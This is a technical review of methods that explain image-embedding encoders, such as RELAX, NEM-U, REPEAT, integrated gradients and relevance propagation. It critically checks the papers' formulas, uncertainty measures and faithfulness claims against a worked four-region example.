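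Because the map is an average of similarities, using a distance in the formula inverts it. In the example, the mean Euclidean distance from h is 1.16 when the face is visible and 2.43 when the sky is, so the sky would rank first. This may explain why, in the RELAX paper's test on 100 photographs from PASCAL VOC, the top-ranked pixel of the supervised encoder's map lay on an object 85.0% of the time with the cosine but only 31.7% with the Euclidean distance. Wickstrøm and colleagues take this result as evidence that direction carries more information than length. But they don't mention reversing the sign of the distance when they describe the test, and one would also expect low scores from inverted maps.

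*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses the same masks and also compares distances, but builds the map differently. It ranks the masks by the cosine distance between each masked image and a second, fixed input, filters them by rank, and adds up those that remain. The second input can be another image or, with CLIP, a caption.

### What to put in place of hidden pixels

Multiplying a pixel by 0 replaces it with whatever colour 0 stands for. That colour is black if the multiplication comes before the usual normalisation, which subtracts the average colour of the training images, and that average colour if it comes afterwards. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) sets hidden patches to 0 after normalisation, so that they send no signal forward. Either way, the encoder receives a picture with large flat areas, unlike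 the photographs it was trained on. A drop in similarity may then come from the flat areas as well as from the missing content.

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested an alternative that fills the hidden areas with random noise. For each pixel position, the noise has the same mean and spread as the pixels at that position across the dataset. They compared the resulting maps with object outlines and boxes on three encoders:

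| Encoder | Comparisons won by zeros | Difference in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5 of 6 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| SimCLR | 6 of 6 | 0.7 to 3.0 |
| SwAV | 1 of 6 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

They conclude that the unnatural pixel values did not affect the explanations. The test supports only a narrower claim, that zeros are no worse than this kind of noise at producing maps that overlap with objects. Two maps can overlap with objects to a similar degree and still differ, and overlap doesn't measure faithfulness. An image that is half noise is also unnatural, since the noise matches photographs only one pixel at a time.

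### Explaining a search engine for liver scans

*A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues, 2022) uses RELAX to find out why a search engine for CT scans returned poor results. A doctor submits one slice from a scan of the abdomen, and the system returns the five stored slices with the most similar embeddings. The doctor could, for example, compare a patient's new scan with earlier ones to see whether a tumour has grown.

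The first encoder was a ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs. For one query, two of the five results contained no liver. The RELAX maps highlighted the spine and ribs, not the organs. The researchers suspect that an encoder trained on photographs relies on hard edges, which bones have and organs mostly lack.

They then trained the encoder further on unlabelled CT slices. One version used the standard SimSiam method. In the other, the two altered copies of each slice also differed in the range of pixel intensities they kept, and the narrower range removed most tissue other than the liver and some nearby organs. In the examples for the second version, the maps mostly moved to the liver. For one query, all five results showed the liver, which would be a full success by retrieval score alone, but the maps highlighted the kidneys. Kidneys often appear in the same slices as the liver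 and have similar intensities, so they are a useful clue for finding liver slices.

The researchers also measured, across cases, what share of the highest-ranked pixels lay inside the liver's outline. The share was 5.0% for the original encoder, 13.6% after standard training and 16.2% with the intensity ranges. The last two results overlapped across five training runs, and both encoders scored 17.5% on scans from a second source. The clear gain therefore comes from training on CT images, with or without the intensity ranges. Even for the best encoder, more than four fifths of the top pixels were outside the liver.

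Since each map explains only one slice's own embedding, the maps suggest but don't prove that the spine caused the poor matches.

### Training a network to predict the mask

RELAX runs the encoder 3,000 times per image, which takes about 2 seconds on a fast graphics card. That is fast enough for a handful of scans but too slow for video. Møller and colleagues avoid the repeated runs with NEM-U, which trains a second network to predict a good mask directly.

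NEM-U builds on the U-Net, a standard design for outlining objects. The first half of a U-Net shrinks an image to a small grid of features, and the second half enlarges the grid back to full size, with connections that carry detail across from each level of the first half. In NEM-U, the first half is the encoder under study, whose weights stay frozen, and only the second half, the decoder, is trained. The decoder has 9 to 10 million weights and outputs a mask value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Vision transformers don't produce progressively smaller grids, so NEM-U rearranges their patch vectors into the shape the decoder needs.

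No one needs to label the training images, because the loss comes from the encoder itself. For each image, the encoder embeds the original, the part that the mask keeps and the part that it hides. Let a be the cosine between the kept part and the original, b the cosine between the kept part and the hidden part, and |m| the share of the image that the mask keeps. The loss that the paper describes is

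$$L = -\lambda_1 a + a\,b + \lambda_2 |m|$$

with λ₁ = 1.5 and λ₂ = 1. The first term rewards masks whose visible part alone nearly reproduces the embedding. A mask that kept everything would satisfy this perfectly, so the last term charges for every pixel kept. The middle term is meant to push mask values towards 0 or 1. If a mask only half covers an object, the object influences both the kept and the hidden part, and their embeddings become similar. Multiplying b by a makes this penalty count mainly when the kept part already resembles the original.

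However, the printed formula has −ab where the description implies +ab, so it rewards the similarity it is described as penalising. The four-region example shows how much the sign can matter. In the table, each region counts as a quarter of the image, and any cosine with an empty embedding is again set to 0.

| Kept regions | a | b | Share kept | Loss as described | Loss as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
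| Face | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −1.49 |
| Body | 0.949 | 0.894 | 0.25 | −0.32 | **−2.02** |
| Face and body | 0.976 | 0.243 | 0.50 | −0.73 | −1.20 |
| Face and grass | 0.990 | 0.894 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −1.87 |
| Face, body and grass | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | **−0.75** | −0.75 |

The loss described in the text selects everything except the sky, but the printed loss selects only the body, because the rest of the image has a similar embedding.

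It is unclear which sign the experiments used, but the paper's measurements on VOC offer some evidence. For DINO, the embedding of the kept part had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original embedding, and that of the hidden part only 0.68, as one would hope. For SwAV and SimCLR, the hidden pixels reproduced the embedding better than the kept ones, with similarities of 0.95 against 0.90 for SwAV and 0.93 against 0.90 for SimCLR. The sign printed in the paper would encourage this, but so would the size of the hidden part, which made up almost four fifths of the image. In either case, a small mask shows that its pixels are nearly enough to produce the embedding, but not that the rest of the image is unimportant.

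The researchers chose the two weights by looking at masks and picking values that made them compact and coherent. The method therefore favors masks that look plausible, even though a faithful mask might be scattered. For the supervised encoder on VOC, the share of the mask lying inside object boxes ranged from 0.46 to 0.85 across the nine weight settings they tried, although they describe the method as robust to these weights. What replaces the hidden pixels also matters for some encoders. Training with noise instead of zeros lowered the same share from 0.82 to 0.50 for the supervised encoder but raised it from 0.71 to 0.75 for SimCLR.

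Training used ten passes over 2,501 images from VOC or 10,000 from another collection, COCO. After training, a map takes 0.002 seconds, about a thousandth of the time RELAX needs. Even a single gradient map takes longer, at 0.007 seconds, because it requires a backward pass through the encoder.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, report that NEMt, a related network for a ResNet-50 classifier, took 335 seconds to train on 10,000 images. With that training time included, predicting masks would become faster than RELAX after fewer than 200 images.

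### A ranking of pixels or a set of pixels

RELAX and NEM-U both produce a grid of numbers, but the numbers mean different things. RELAX ranks pixels by importance, so a user can select the top 5% or the top 20%. NEM-U finds a set of pixels that together nearly reproduce the embedding. Its mask values vary between 0 and 1, but Møller and colleagues warn that their order carries little information.

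A set of pixels is easier to check than separate importance scores, because running the encoder once on the masked image shows whether the set has the claimed effect on the embedding. It also avoids scoring each pixel separately, which is useful because a single pixel rarely means much by itself. However, the loss weights determine the set's size, so a user who wants a smaller set has to train again.

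A ranking of regions can give the best selection at every size only if the best two regions include the best single region. Selecting a single set doesn't require this. The assumption fails for the four-region encoder, where the best single region to keep is the body, with a cosine of 0.949, but the best pair is the face and the grass, with 0.990. No ranking can give both selections. Møller and colleagues call the assumption monotonicity and concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many real models. They also point out that anyone who shows one graded map of an image implicitly assumes it.

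Their 2026 method, Ra-NEM, keeps the architecture of NEM-U but learns to rank pixels. For each training image, it draws a random number k, keeps the k pixels with the highest scores and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. It then measures the probability the model still gives its original answer. Random noise added to the scores makes the network try different selections. Averaged over all k, this probability is the area under the insertion curve, so the network learns to maximise a common measure of faithfulness. Ra-NEM needs no weights to balance accuracy against the size of the selection. The choice of replacement during training made little difference.

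Even a ranking optimised in this way is one of several reasonable rankings. If the example uses the cosine with h instead of the probability, the best order is body, face, grass, sky, with an average of 0.981. The RELAX order, which starts with the face, gets 0.968. The body is therefore the best region to start with when building up the image. But hiding the face from the full image changes its embedding the most, and far more than hiding the body does.

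Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM only on classifiers, although their definitions also allow embedding similarity as the quantity to preserve. After 12 to 16 minutes of training, Ra-NEM produced a map in 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE. It ranked only fifth of nine methods on VGG16, an older network and one of the four classifiers. Møller and colleagues explain that Ra-NEM predicts a map from what it learned in training and never tests that map on the image, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

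### What a trained explainer can miss

RELAX runs new tests on the encoder for every image, whereas a trained explainer relies on what it learned from other images and, in some designs, from another version of the model. NEM-U's masks for SimCLR covered 21% of the image after training on VOC and 6% after training on COCO. The test images also differed, so the training set may not explain the whole difference, but Møller and colleagues also say that the training data biases the masks.

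Recent trained explainers differ in how they learn and in what they look at:

- *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) hides random sets of image regions, measures the effect on the model's confidence, and trains an estimator to predict that effect from the model's attention patterns. The prediction for a set of regions is the sum of their separate scores. It therefore cannot express that two regions can stand in for each other, as the body and grass do in the example.
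- *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) includes a test of an explainer trained on ImageNet and applied to ten other tasks without further training. Its maps beat random ones in 38 of 40 comparisons of faithfulness. This suggests that some of what it learned carries over, although random maps are an easy opponent.
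- Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, also train a network to rank pixels by deletion and insertion. Theirs views the image through its own DINOv3 encoder, not through the layers of the classifier it explains. Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. The total time falls below that of slower methods after roughly 1,200 to 19,000 maps, depending on the method.

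Schinagl and colleagues also tested an explainer after its model had changed. They took a vision transformer for which they already had a trained explainer and trained the transformer further on ImageNet, with a small white circle added to every picture of sunglasses. The model learned to use the circle as a shortcut and correctly labelled every picture of sunglasses that had one. The explainer, trained on the original model, highlighted the features it normally highlights for sunglasses and missed the circle.

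Training the explainer for a few more steps on the single image, using the altered model's responses, could repair the map. Over five steps, the highlighted area moved to the circle. But even three steps raise the time per map from 0.016 to 0.55 seconds, which loses much of the speed that justified training an explainer.

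## Judging how certain an importance map is

RELAX draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same image give slightly different maps. Papers on explaining embeddings often attach an "uncertainty" to such maps, but the word can mean three different things:

- **Sampling error** is the gap between a pixel's value from a few thousand masks and the value that all possible masks would give. It shrinks as the number of masks grows.
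- **Spread** is how much the similarity varies from mask to mask while the pixel is visible. It depends on the encoder and the image, and adding masks doesn't reduce it.
- **Doubt about importance** is the chance that a new run would move the pixel across the line between important and unimportant.

### How many masks are enough

Wickstrøm and colleagues derive a number of masks, N, that limits the sampling error. Each mask adds between 0 and 1/N to a pixel's average, so replacing one mask with another changes the average by at most 1/N. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of many independent random inputs, the chance of an error of t or more is then at most 2exp(−2Nt²). Setting this chance to δ and solving for N gives

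$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

Their preprint states that 3,000 masks ensure an error below 0.01 with 99% probability, but the formula requires about 26,500 masks for that (t = 0.01, δ = 0.01). At that probability, 3,000 masks guarantee only an error below about 0.03. The journal version by Wickstrøm and colleagues repeats the claim.

The figure of 0.03 applies to one pixel at a time. The same reasoning gives about 0.05 for all 50,176 pixels of a map at once. The formula also assumes that RELAX divides by N. In the experiments, it divides by the sum of the mask values instead, so a pixel's value depends only on the masks that show it. If half of 3,000 all-or-nothing masks show a pixel, the guarantee for that pixel is about 0.04.

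The actual error is much smaller than any of these limits. Wickstrøm and colleagues measured it on ten photographs, using the average of ten runs with 10,000 masks each as the true value. They explain that the bound is higher because it allows for similarities of 0, which almost never occur because a mask always leaves part of the image visible.

Small errors still matter because the values in a map can be very close together. In Wickstrøm and colleagues' example map for a ResNet-50, all the RELAX values lie between about 0.79 and 0.81. A guarantee that the error is at most 0.03 allows errors larger than that range, so it cannot by itself show that any pixel is more important than another. A more useful check is to run the method again with new masks and compare the maps. *GeoXplain* (2026) did this for RISE on weather models. The average correlation between maps from independent sets of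 masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered only nine cases and no image embeddings, but 0.68 is low for two maps of the same thing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that RISE typically needs thousands of masks and recommends reporting their number, size and spacing.

Wickstrøm and colleagues later tried to lower the requirement for REPEAT, a method that computes each map ten times. They masked 1,000 photographs 1,000 times each and found similarities between a = 0.50 and b = 0.84 for a ResNet-18. Their revised formula multiplies the old one by this range:

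$$N \ge (b-a)\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

They report that 1,258 masks are enough to keep the error below 0.035 with 95% probability. The table shows what the formula gives for two choices of range, and what it gives when the range is squared, as their proof actually requires.

| Range of one mask's contribution | Formula as printed | With the range squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.84 | 512 masks | 175 masks |
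| 0 to 0.84 | 1,265 masks | 1,063 masks |

The reported 1,258 doesn't fit the stated range of 0.50 to 0.84, but it nearly fits a range that starts at 0. Starting at 0 is correct because a hidden pixel contributes 0 to the average whatever the similarity. Omitting the square from the formula only makes the count higher than necessary. They accept an error of 0.04 and use about 1,000 masks per map, which is enough under either version of the formula. However, 0.84 is the highest similarity they observed with one encoder on one photo collection, and other encoders may exceed it.

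### How much the similarity varies

Along with each pixel's importance, RELAX reports a variance. Apart from a small correction, the pseudocode computes

$$U_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n \big(s(h,\bar h_n) - \bar R_{ij}\big)^2 M_{ij}(n)}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}$$

A pixel's uncertainty is the average squared distance between the similarities and their mean, with more weight on masks that show the pixel. Wickstrøm and colleagues reason that if the similarities for a pixel vary widely, its importance is uncertain.

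The four-region encoder casts doubt on this reading. The values below come from all 16 masks, so they contain no sampling error.

| Region | RELAX value | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, face | 0.965 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| B, body | 0.931 | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| C, grass | 0.809 | 0.050 | 0.224 |
| D, sky | 0.757 | 0.111 | 0.333 |

The sky has the largest variance, although its contribution is exactly zero under every mask. Its similarities vary because the other regions appear and disappear. When the face is visible, the cosine is always close to 1, so it varies little. The variance therefore ranks the regions in exactly the reverse order of their importance, and adds little to the importance ranking. Real photographs may behave similarly. In Wickstrøm and colleagues' examples, the most important object, such as a bird or an elephant in the foreground, also has the lowest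 variance.

The variance does let us estimate the sampling error. Dividing a pixel's standard deviation by the square root of the number of masks that show the pixel gives the typical error of its mean. With 3,000 masks, half of which show each region, the error is about 0.001 for the face and 0.009 for the sky. Using four times as many masks would halve both errors but leave the standard deviations in the table unchanged.

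Wickstrøm and colleagues' U-RELAX filters by variance, setting a pixel's importance to zero unless its variance is below a threshold, by default the median variance in the image. In the example, this keeps the face and body and removes the grass and sky. In a photograph of two birds, it removes the one in the background.

They report that the filter makes maps more faithful. Their score, called monotonicity, correlates the importance values with the uncertainty in a classifier's probability estimates. The results for three ResNet-50 encoders depend on which classifier they used:

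| Encoder | AlexNet: RELAX | AlexNet: U-RELAX | VGG13: RELAX | VGG13: U-RELAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 18.3 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 29.3 |
| SimCLR | 20.2 | 22.9 | 28.3 | 26.1 |
| SwAV | 21.3 | 18.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |

The filter helps in three of the six comparisons and hurts in the other three. With AlexNet, it also improves the scores for two vision transformers, from 17.7 to 24.9 and from 15.4 to 23.7. AlexNet and VGG13 are separate from the encoder that the map explains, so none of these scores directly measures faithfulness to that encoder.

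The score is also sensitive to the threshold. Lowering the threshold from the mean variance to 95% of the mean cut SimCLR's score with AlexNet from 21.8 to 11.8, well below the score without any filter. A likely reason is that the variances in real maps are almost equal, so a slightly lower threshold can remove a large part of the map. Wickstrøm and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly RELAX's uncertainty spreads over the pixels of an image. They got 10.82 on photographs from PASCAL VOC, which is, to two decimals, the highest possible value for a map of 224 by 224 pixels.

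### Whether a pixel is important at all

The REPEAT paper by Wickstrøm and colleagues argues that variance answers the wrong question. Suppose that any value above 2 counts as important, and that two pixels have the values 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2. RELAX would call the second pixel uncertain, even though both are clearly above 2. REPEAT instead estimates how consistently a pixel passes the threshold:

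1. Run RELAX ten times with new masks.
2. In each map, mark a pixel as important if its value is at least the map's mean.
3. Let p be the share of the ten maps that mark the pixel, and report p(1 − p) as its uncertainty.

The uncertainty is 0 if all ten maps agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if they split evenly. In practice, REPEAT also weights each mark by the pixel's value divided by the largest value in that map. This helps rank the important pixels, but p is then no longer just the share of maps that mark the pixel. In the four-region example, the mean is 0.866, so with enough masks every map marks the face and body and no map marks the grass or sky. The body still gets p = 0.931/0.965 = 0.965 and an uncertainty of 0.034, even though all the maps agree. The sky gets an uncertainty of 0, whereas it had the highest variance under RELAX.

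Using thirty maps instead of ten, or setting the threshold in any of three other ways, changed the overlap with objects by at most a few thousandths. But ten maps are too few to estimate a probability precisely. A pixel that passes the threshold 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing it in all ten maps, which would make it look more certain than it is.

The result also depends on the number of masks per map. As this number grows, each pixel's value settles on one side of the threshold and the disagreement between maps disappears. Wickstrøm and colleagues give greater diversity between maps as a reason for using fewer masks. REPEAT therefore measures whether sampling error could change a pixel's label, and its values are comparable only between runs with the same number of masks. A pixel can also be confidently labelled important yet matter little in absolute terms, because some pixels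 are above the mean in any map, even a map of a nearly uniform picture.

### Testing the uncertainty estimates

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) proposes randomising a network's weights layer by layer and checking that the uncertainty of its explanations rises. Wickstrøm and colleagues use a related test that compares the trained network with a fully randomised one. The score is positive when the randomised network's uncertainty map is more complex, as measured by entropy. Entropy describes how the uncertainty is distributed rather than how much there is, so this test does not check whether uncertainty rises.

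They also tested whether uncertainty can identify unfamiliar images. They mixed PASCAL VOC photographs with EuroSAT satellite images or FashionMNIST clothing pictures, and combined each image's uncertainties into one number. A statistical model then sorted these numbers into two groups without using labels, and they treated the group with higher uncertainty as unfamiliar.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means every unfamiliar image scored below every familiar one, so the scores separate the two kinds of image perfectly but in the wrong direction.

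| Test and encoder | Integrated gradients | RELAX | REPEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights, ResNet-50 | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| Randomised weights, vision transformer | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Satellite images, ResNet-50 (AUROC) | 0.998 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Satellite images, vision transformer (AUROC) | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.973 |
| Clothing, ResNet-50 (AUROC) | 0.996 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Clothing, vision transformer (AUROC) | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

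Only REPEAT had positive scores for randomised weights, and two other gradient methods also scored below zero. REPEAT detected satellite images about as well when the ten maps came from Kernel SHAP, which also hides random parts of the image, as when they came from RELAX.

Where RELAX's AUROC is 0.000, its variance still distinguishes photographs from the other images, because treating low variance as the sign of an unfamiliar image would raise the AUROC to 1.000. But a user would have to know the right direction in advance, and for some methods it changes with the encoder. For integrated gradients on satellite images, the AUROC was 0.998 with the ResNet-50 and 0.002 with the transformer.

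REPEAT has the same problem with clothing. Wickstrøm and colleagues suspect the black background of these pictures, which they enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels. The transformer's maps may mark the black patches as unimportant with low uncertainty, which lowers the total. The satellite results may also be due to the pictures' appearance, with the opposite effect on REPEAT. If a picture shows the same field or forest everywhere, hiding parts of it barely changes the similarity, so RELAX's variance is low. All the pixels then have nearly the same importance, and chance decides which ones pass REPEAT's threshold, so REPEAT's uncertainty is high. If so, REPEAT partly detects pictures without a distinct subject, whether or not the encoder is familiar with them.

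Wickstrøm and colleagues also tested whether REPEAT can detect poisoned images, which an attacker has altered with a subtle pattern to spoil the training of an encoder. They mixed clean and poisoned images from CIFAR-10 in nine proportions, from 10% to 90% poisoned. REPEAT's total uncertainty detected the poisoned images with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.87, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for its total importance. They suggest that the masks disrupt the pattern, so the affected pixels pass the threshold in some maps and not in others. The experiment didn't include RELAX's variance or any other measure of uncertainty, so it doesn't show that REPEAT is better suited to the task than those measures.

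### What repeating the masks cannot reveal

None of these measures shows how a map would respond to a small change in the image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for classifiers. The method adds random noise to an image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and records which pixels are in the top K%. A pixel is labelled important or unimportant if more than a share τ of the copies agree, and undecided otherwise. The important and unimportant labels are then guaranteed, with high confidence, to stay the same under any change to the image whose total size is below σΦ⁻¹(τ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers these combined labels, not the original map.

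Errors that all masks share are harder to notice. Ten maps made with the same fill colour for hidden areas and the same target score can agree closely and still be misleading. In the four-region example, whether grass or sky ranks higher depends on how the user treats the empty masks. Whichever treatment the user chooses, ten long runs would agree on the order, and REPEAT would report no uncertainty about either region.

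The choice of fill and mask shape can affect results more than random variation between runs. For SimCLR on COCO photographs, Wickstrøm and colleagues measured the share of maps whose top-ranked pixel lay on an object, and found a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between runs. Filling hidden areas with noise instead of zeros lowered the share by 2.1 points. With square blocks instead of smooth masks, the share was 60.8% for blocks of size 16 and 70.2% for size 20. To include the effect of these choices in an uncertainty estimate, a user has to vary the fill and block size between runs as well as the random masks.

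## Tracing the similarity score back through the network

RELAX needs thousands of encoder runs because it uses only the encoder's output. If the network's weights are available, one backward pass can serve a similar purpose. It applies the chain rule layer by layer from the target score back to the pixels, which gives the score's gradient with respect to every pixel at once.

### Why the gradient of a cosine misbehaves

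The gradient of the cosine between a fixed vector r and the embedding f is

$$\nabla_f \cos(r,f) = \frac{1}{\|f\|}\left(\frac{r}{\|r\|} - \cos(r,f)\,\frac{f}{\|f\|}\right)$$

If r is the image's own embedding, the cosine is 1 and the two terms in the brackets are identical, so the gradient is zero at the original image.

Comparing the image with a different one gives a non-zero gradient, but the gradient-times-input values sum to zero. For example, the search result from the second section has the embedding (1, 3), and its cosine with the example image is 0.707. Multiplying all four region weights by the same factor changes the embedding's length but not its direction, so the cosine stays the same. The gradient-times-input values add up to the effect of this scaling, which is zero.

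| Region | Gradient-times-input | The same, with lengths held constant | Drop in cosine when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, face | −0.212 | 0.212 | −0.283 |
| B, body | 0.071 | 0.283 | 0.107 |
| C, grass | 0.141 | 0.212 | 0.170 |
| D, sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.707 | |

There are three common remedies. The first is to explain the dot product, which gives the regions 12, 6, 2 and 0 when the image is compared with itself. The second is to compare the image with an altered view of it, such as its mirror image. The less the alteration affects the embedding, however, the weaker the gradient becomes, because the length of the vector in the brackets is the sine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is only 0.14 at a cosine of 0.99. The third, used in *HiLRP*, is to treat the cosine's denominator as a constant, which gives shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 when the image is compared with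 itself.

Holding the denominator constant can give a region the wrong sign. In the table, the face gets a positive value, yet hiding it raises the cosine with the search result from 0.707 to 0.990. The ordinary gradient gives every region the right sign and ranks the regions correctly, although its values sum to zero. That sum is a problem only if the values are to be read as shares of the similarity.

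### Integrated gradients

A gradient can also be zero because the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the image x:

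$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The values add up to s(x) − s(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they recommend checking the sum for each map.

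With a black reference, the dot product in the four-region example again gives 12, 6, 2 and 0, but the cosine with the original gives zero for every region. Fading the whole image to black shortens the embedding without changing its direction, so the cosine stays at 1 and its gradient is zero along the path until the embedding itself becomes zero. Real encoders add constants in their layers and give a black image a nonzero embedding, so fading does change the embedding's direction. How much the direction changes, and where on the path, depends on the encoder.

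A different reference gives a different map. If the reference is a picture of the grass alone, integrated gradients of the cosine gives the face 0.47, the body 0.08, and the grass and sky 0. These add up to 0.55 because the reference already has a cosine of 0.45 with the image. The grass gets zero because it is the same in both pictures, so the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero. For the same reason, a black reference gives every black pixel zero importance, even those of a black cat.

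Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and has a score near zero. A black image usually qualifies for an object classifier. This is less certain for similarity, because the embeddings of a black image and a photograph need not be at right angles, as a score of zero requires. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to pairs of inputs with integrated Jacobians, and assumes that a black image's similarity is close to zero. Running the encoder once on the black image is enough to check this assumption.

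The straight path is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths preserve completeness and the method's other basic properties, except possibly the equal treatment of interchangeable features. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight path guarantees this equal treatment. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and proves uniqueness from other sets of assumptions.

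Methods that satisfy the agreed properties can still disagree. Suppose the score is the smaller of two feature values, which are (0, 0) in the reference and (1, 3) in the input. Integrated gradients credits the first feature with the score's entire increase of 1. Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over every order of switching the features on, give each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

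### What completeness does not guarantee

Suppose an image has a single feature, with value 0 in the reference and 1 in the image, and the score is 0 for the reference and 0.5 for the image. Any complete method must give the feature an importance of 0.5. But the score might still be rising when the feature reaches 1, or it might have peaked when the feature was 0.8 and now be falling. The importance is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether increasing the feature further would raise the score.

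Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, when a score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's importance depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

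The theorem considers any two ways the score could behave when one feature changes within a limited range, such as rising and falling. It assumes that the reference lies outside this range and that the class of possible models is rich enough, which ordinary neural networks satisfy. Any rule that tries to tell the two behaviours apart from the importance values alone then obeys

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

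Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the model for which it is lowest. No rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for both.

Since this is a worst-case result, it doesn't prove that maps of a particular trained encoder are useless. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a family of simple random curves, they prove that the sign of the importance is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets, then used the maps to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance. On images, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME also did little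 better than chance. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which is a poor model of hiding a whole region, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

These methods still have several uses. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably show whether a score is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. Most methods also work on linear models. In the four-region example, the values 12, 6, 2 and 0 are exactly how much the dot product drops when each region is hidden. The theorem does not apply to changes large enough to include the reference itself. To find out how the embedding depends on the lawn, one can also change the lawn and run the encoder again, which is the kind of direct test Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

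*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently, so the result matters more for claims about a type of encoder than for a map of one fixed encoder.

### Passing relevance back layer by layer

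Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces gradients with a rule for sharing out the score. Suppose input j contributes z_ij to output i of a layer, and these contributions add up to z_i. The rule then passes the output's relevance back in proportion:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_i}\, R_i$$

The shares for each output add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same before and after the layer. This property is called conservation.

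In the four-region encoder, the dot product of the embedding with itself is 4·4 + 2·2 = 20, so the first coordinate starts with a relevance of 16 and the second with 4. The face supplies 3 of the 4 units in the first coordinate and the body supplies 1, so the face gets 12 and the body gets 4. The body and grass each supply half of the second coordinate, so each gets 2. The totals are 12 for the face, 6 for the body, 2 for the grass and 0 for the sky, the same as with gradient-times-input.

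Contributions of opposite sign make the rule unstable. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to an output with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 5 and −4, both much larger in magnitude than the output's. A common adjustment multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before computing the shares. With γ = 0.25, the two inputs receive 2.78 and −1.78. The sum is still 1 and the map is less noisy, but the result now depends on the choice of γ.

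Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, using two small networks that give the same output for every input but subtract a constant at different points in the calculation. Relevance propagation produces different maps for the two networks, whereas gradients and integrated gradients don't. A relevance map therefore reflects how a network computes its output as well as what the output depends on. That may be useful for studying the mechanism, but the map alone doesn't separate these two influences.

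### What transformers require

The proportional rule suits layers that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. A transformer also multiplies attention weights by the vectors they mix, and both depend on the image. Its normalisation layers divide each token by a measure of the token's own size, so without a special rule the relevance sums to zero, as it does with the cosine.

*HiLRP* sorts the operations of a transformer into four types. Linear layers follow the proportional rule with γ. Normalisation layers treat the divisor as a constant. Operations that only rearrange tokens pass relevance along unchanged. For products, the method holds one factor constant. In attention, that factor is the weights, so all the relevance flows through the vectors they mix. In an ablation, this rule kept 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for an earlier rule from AttnLRP. But holding the attention weights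 constant leaves out any influence a region has by changing where the network attends.

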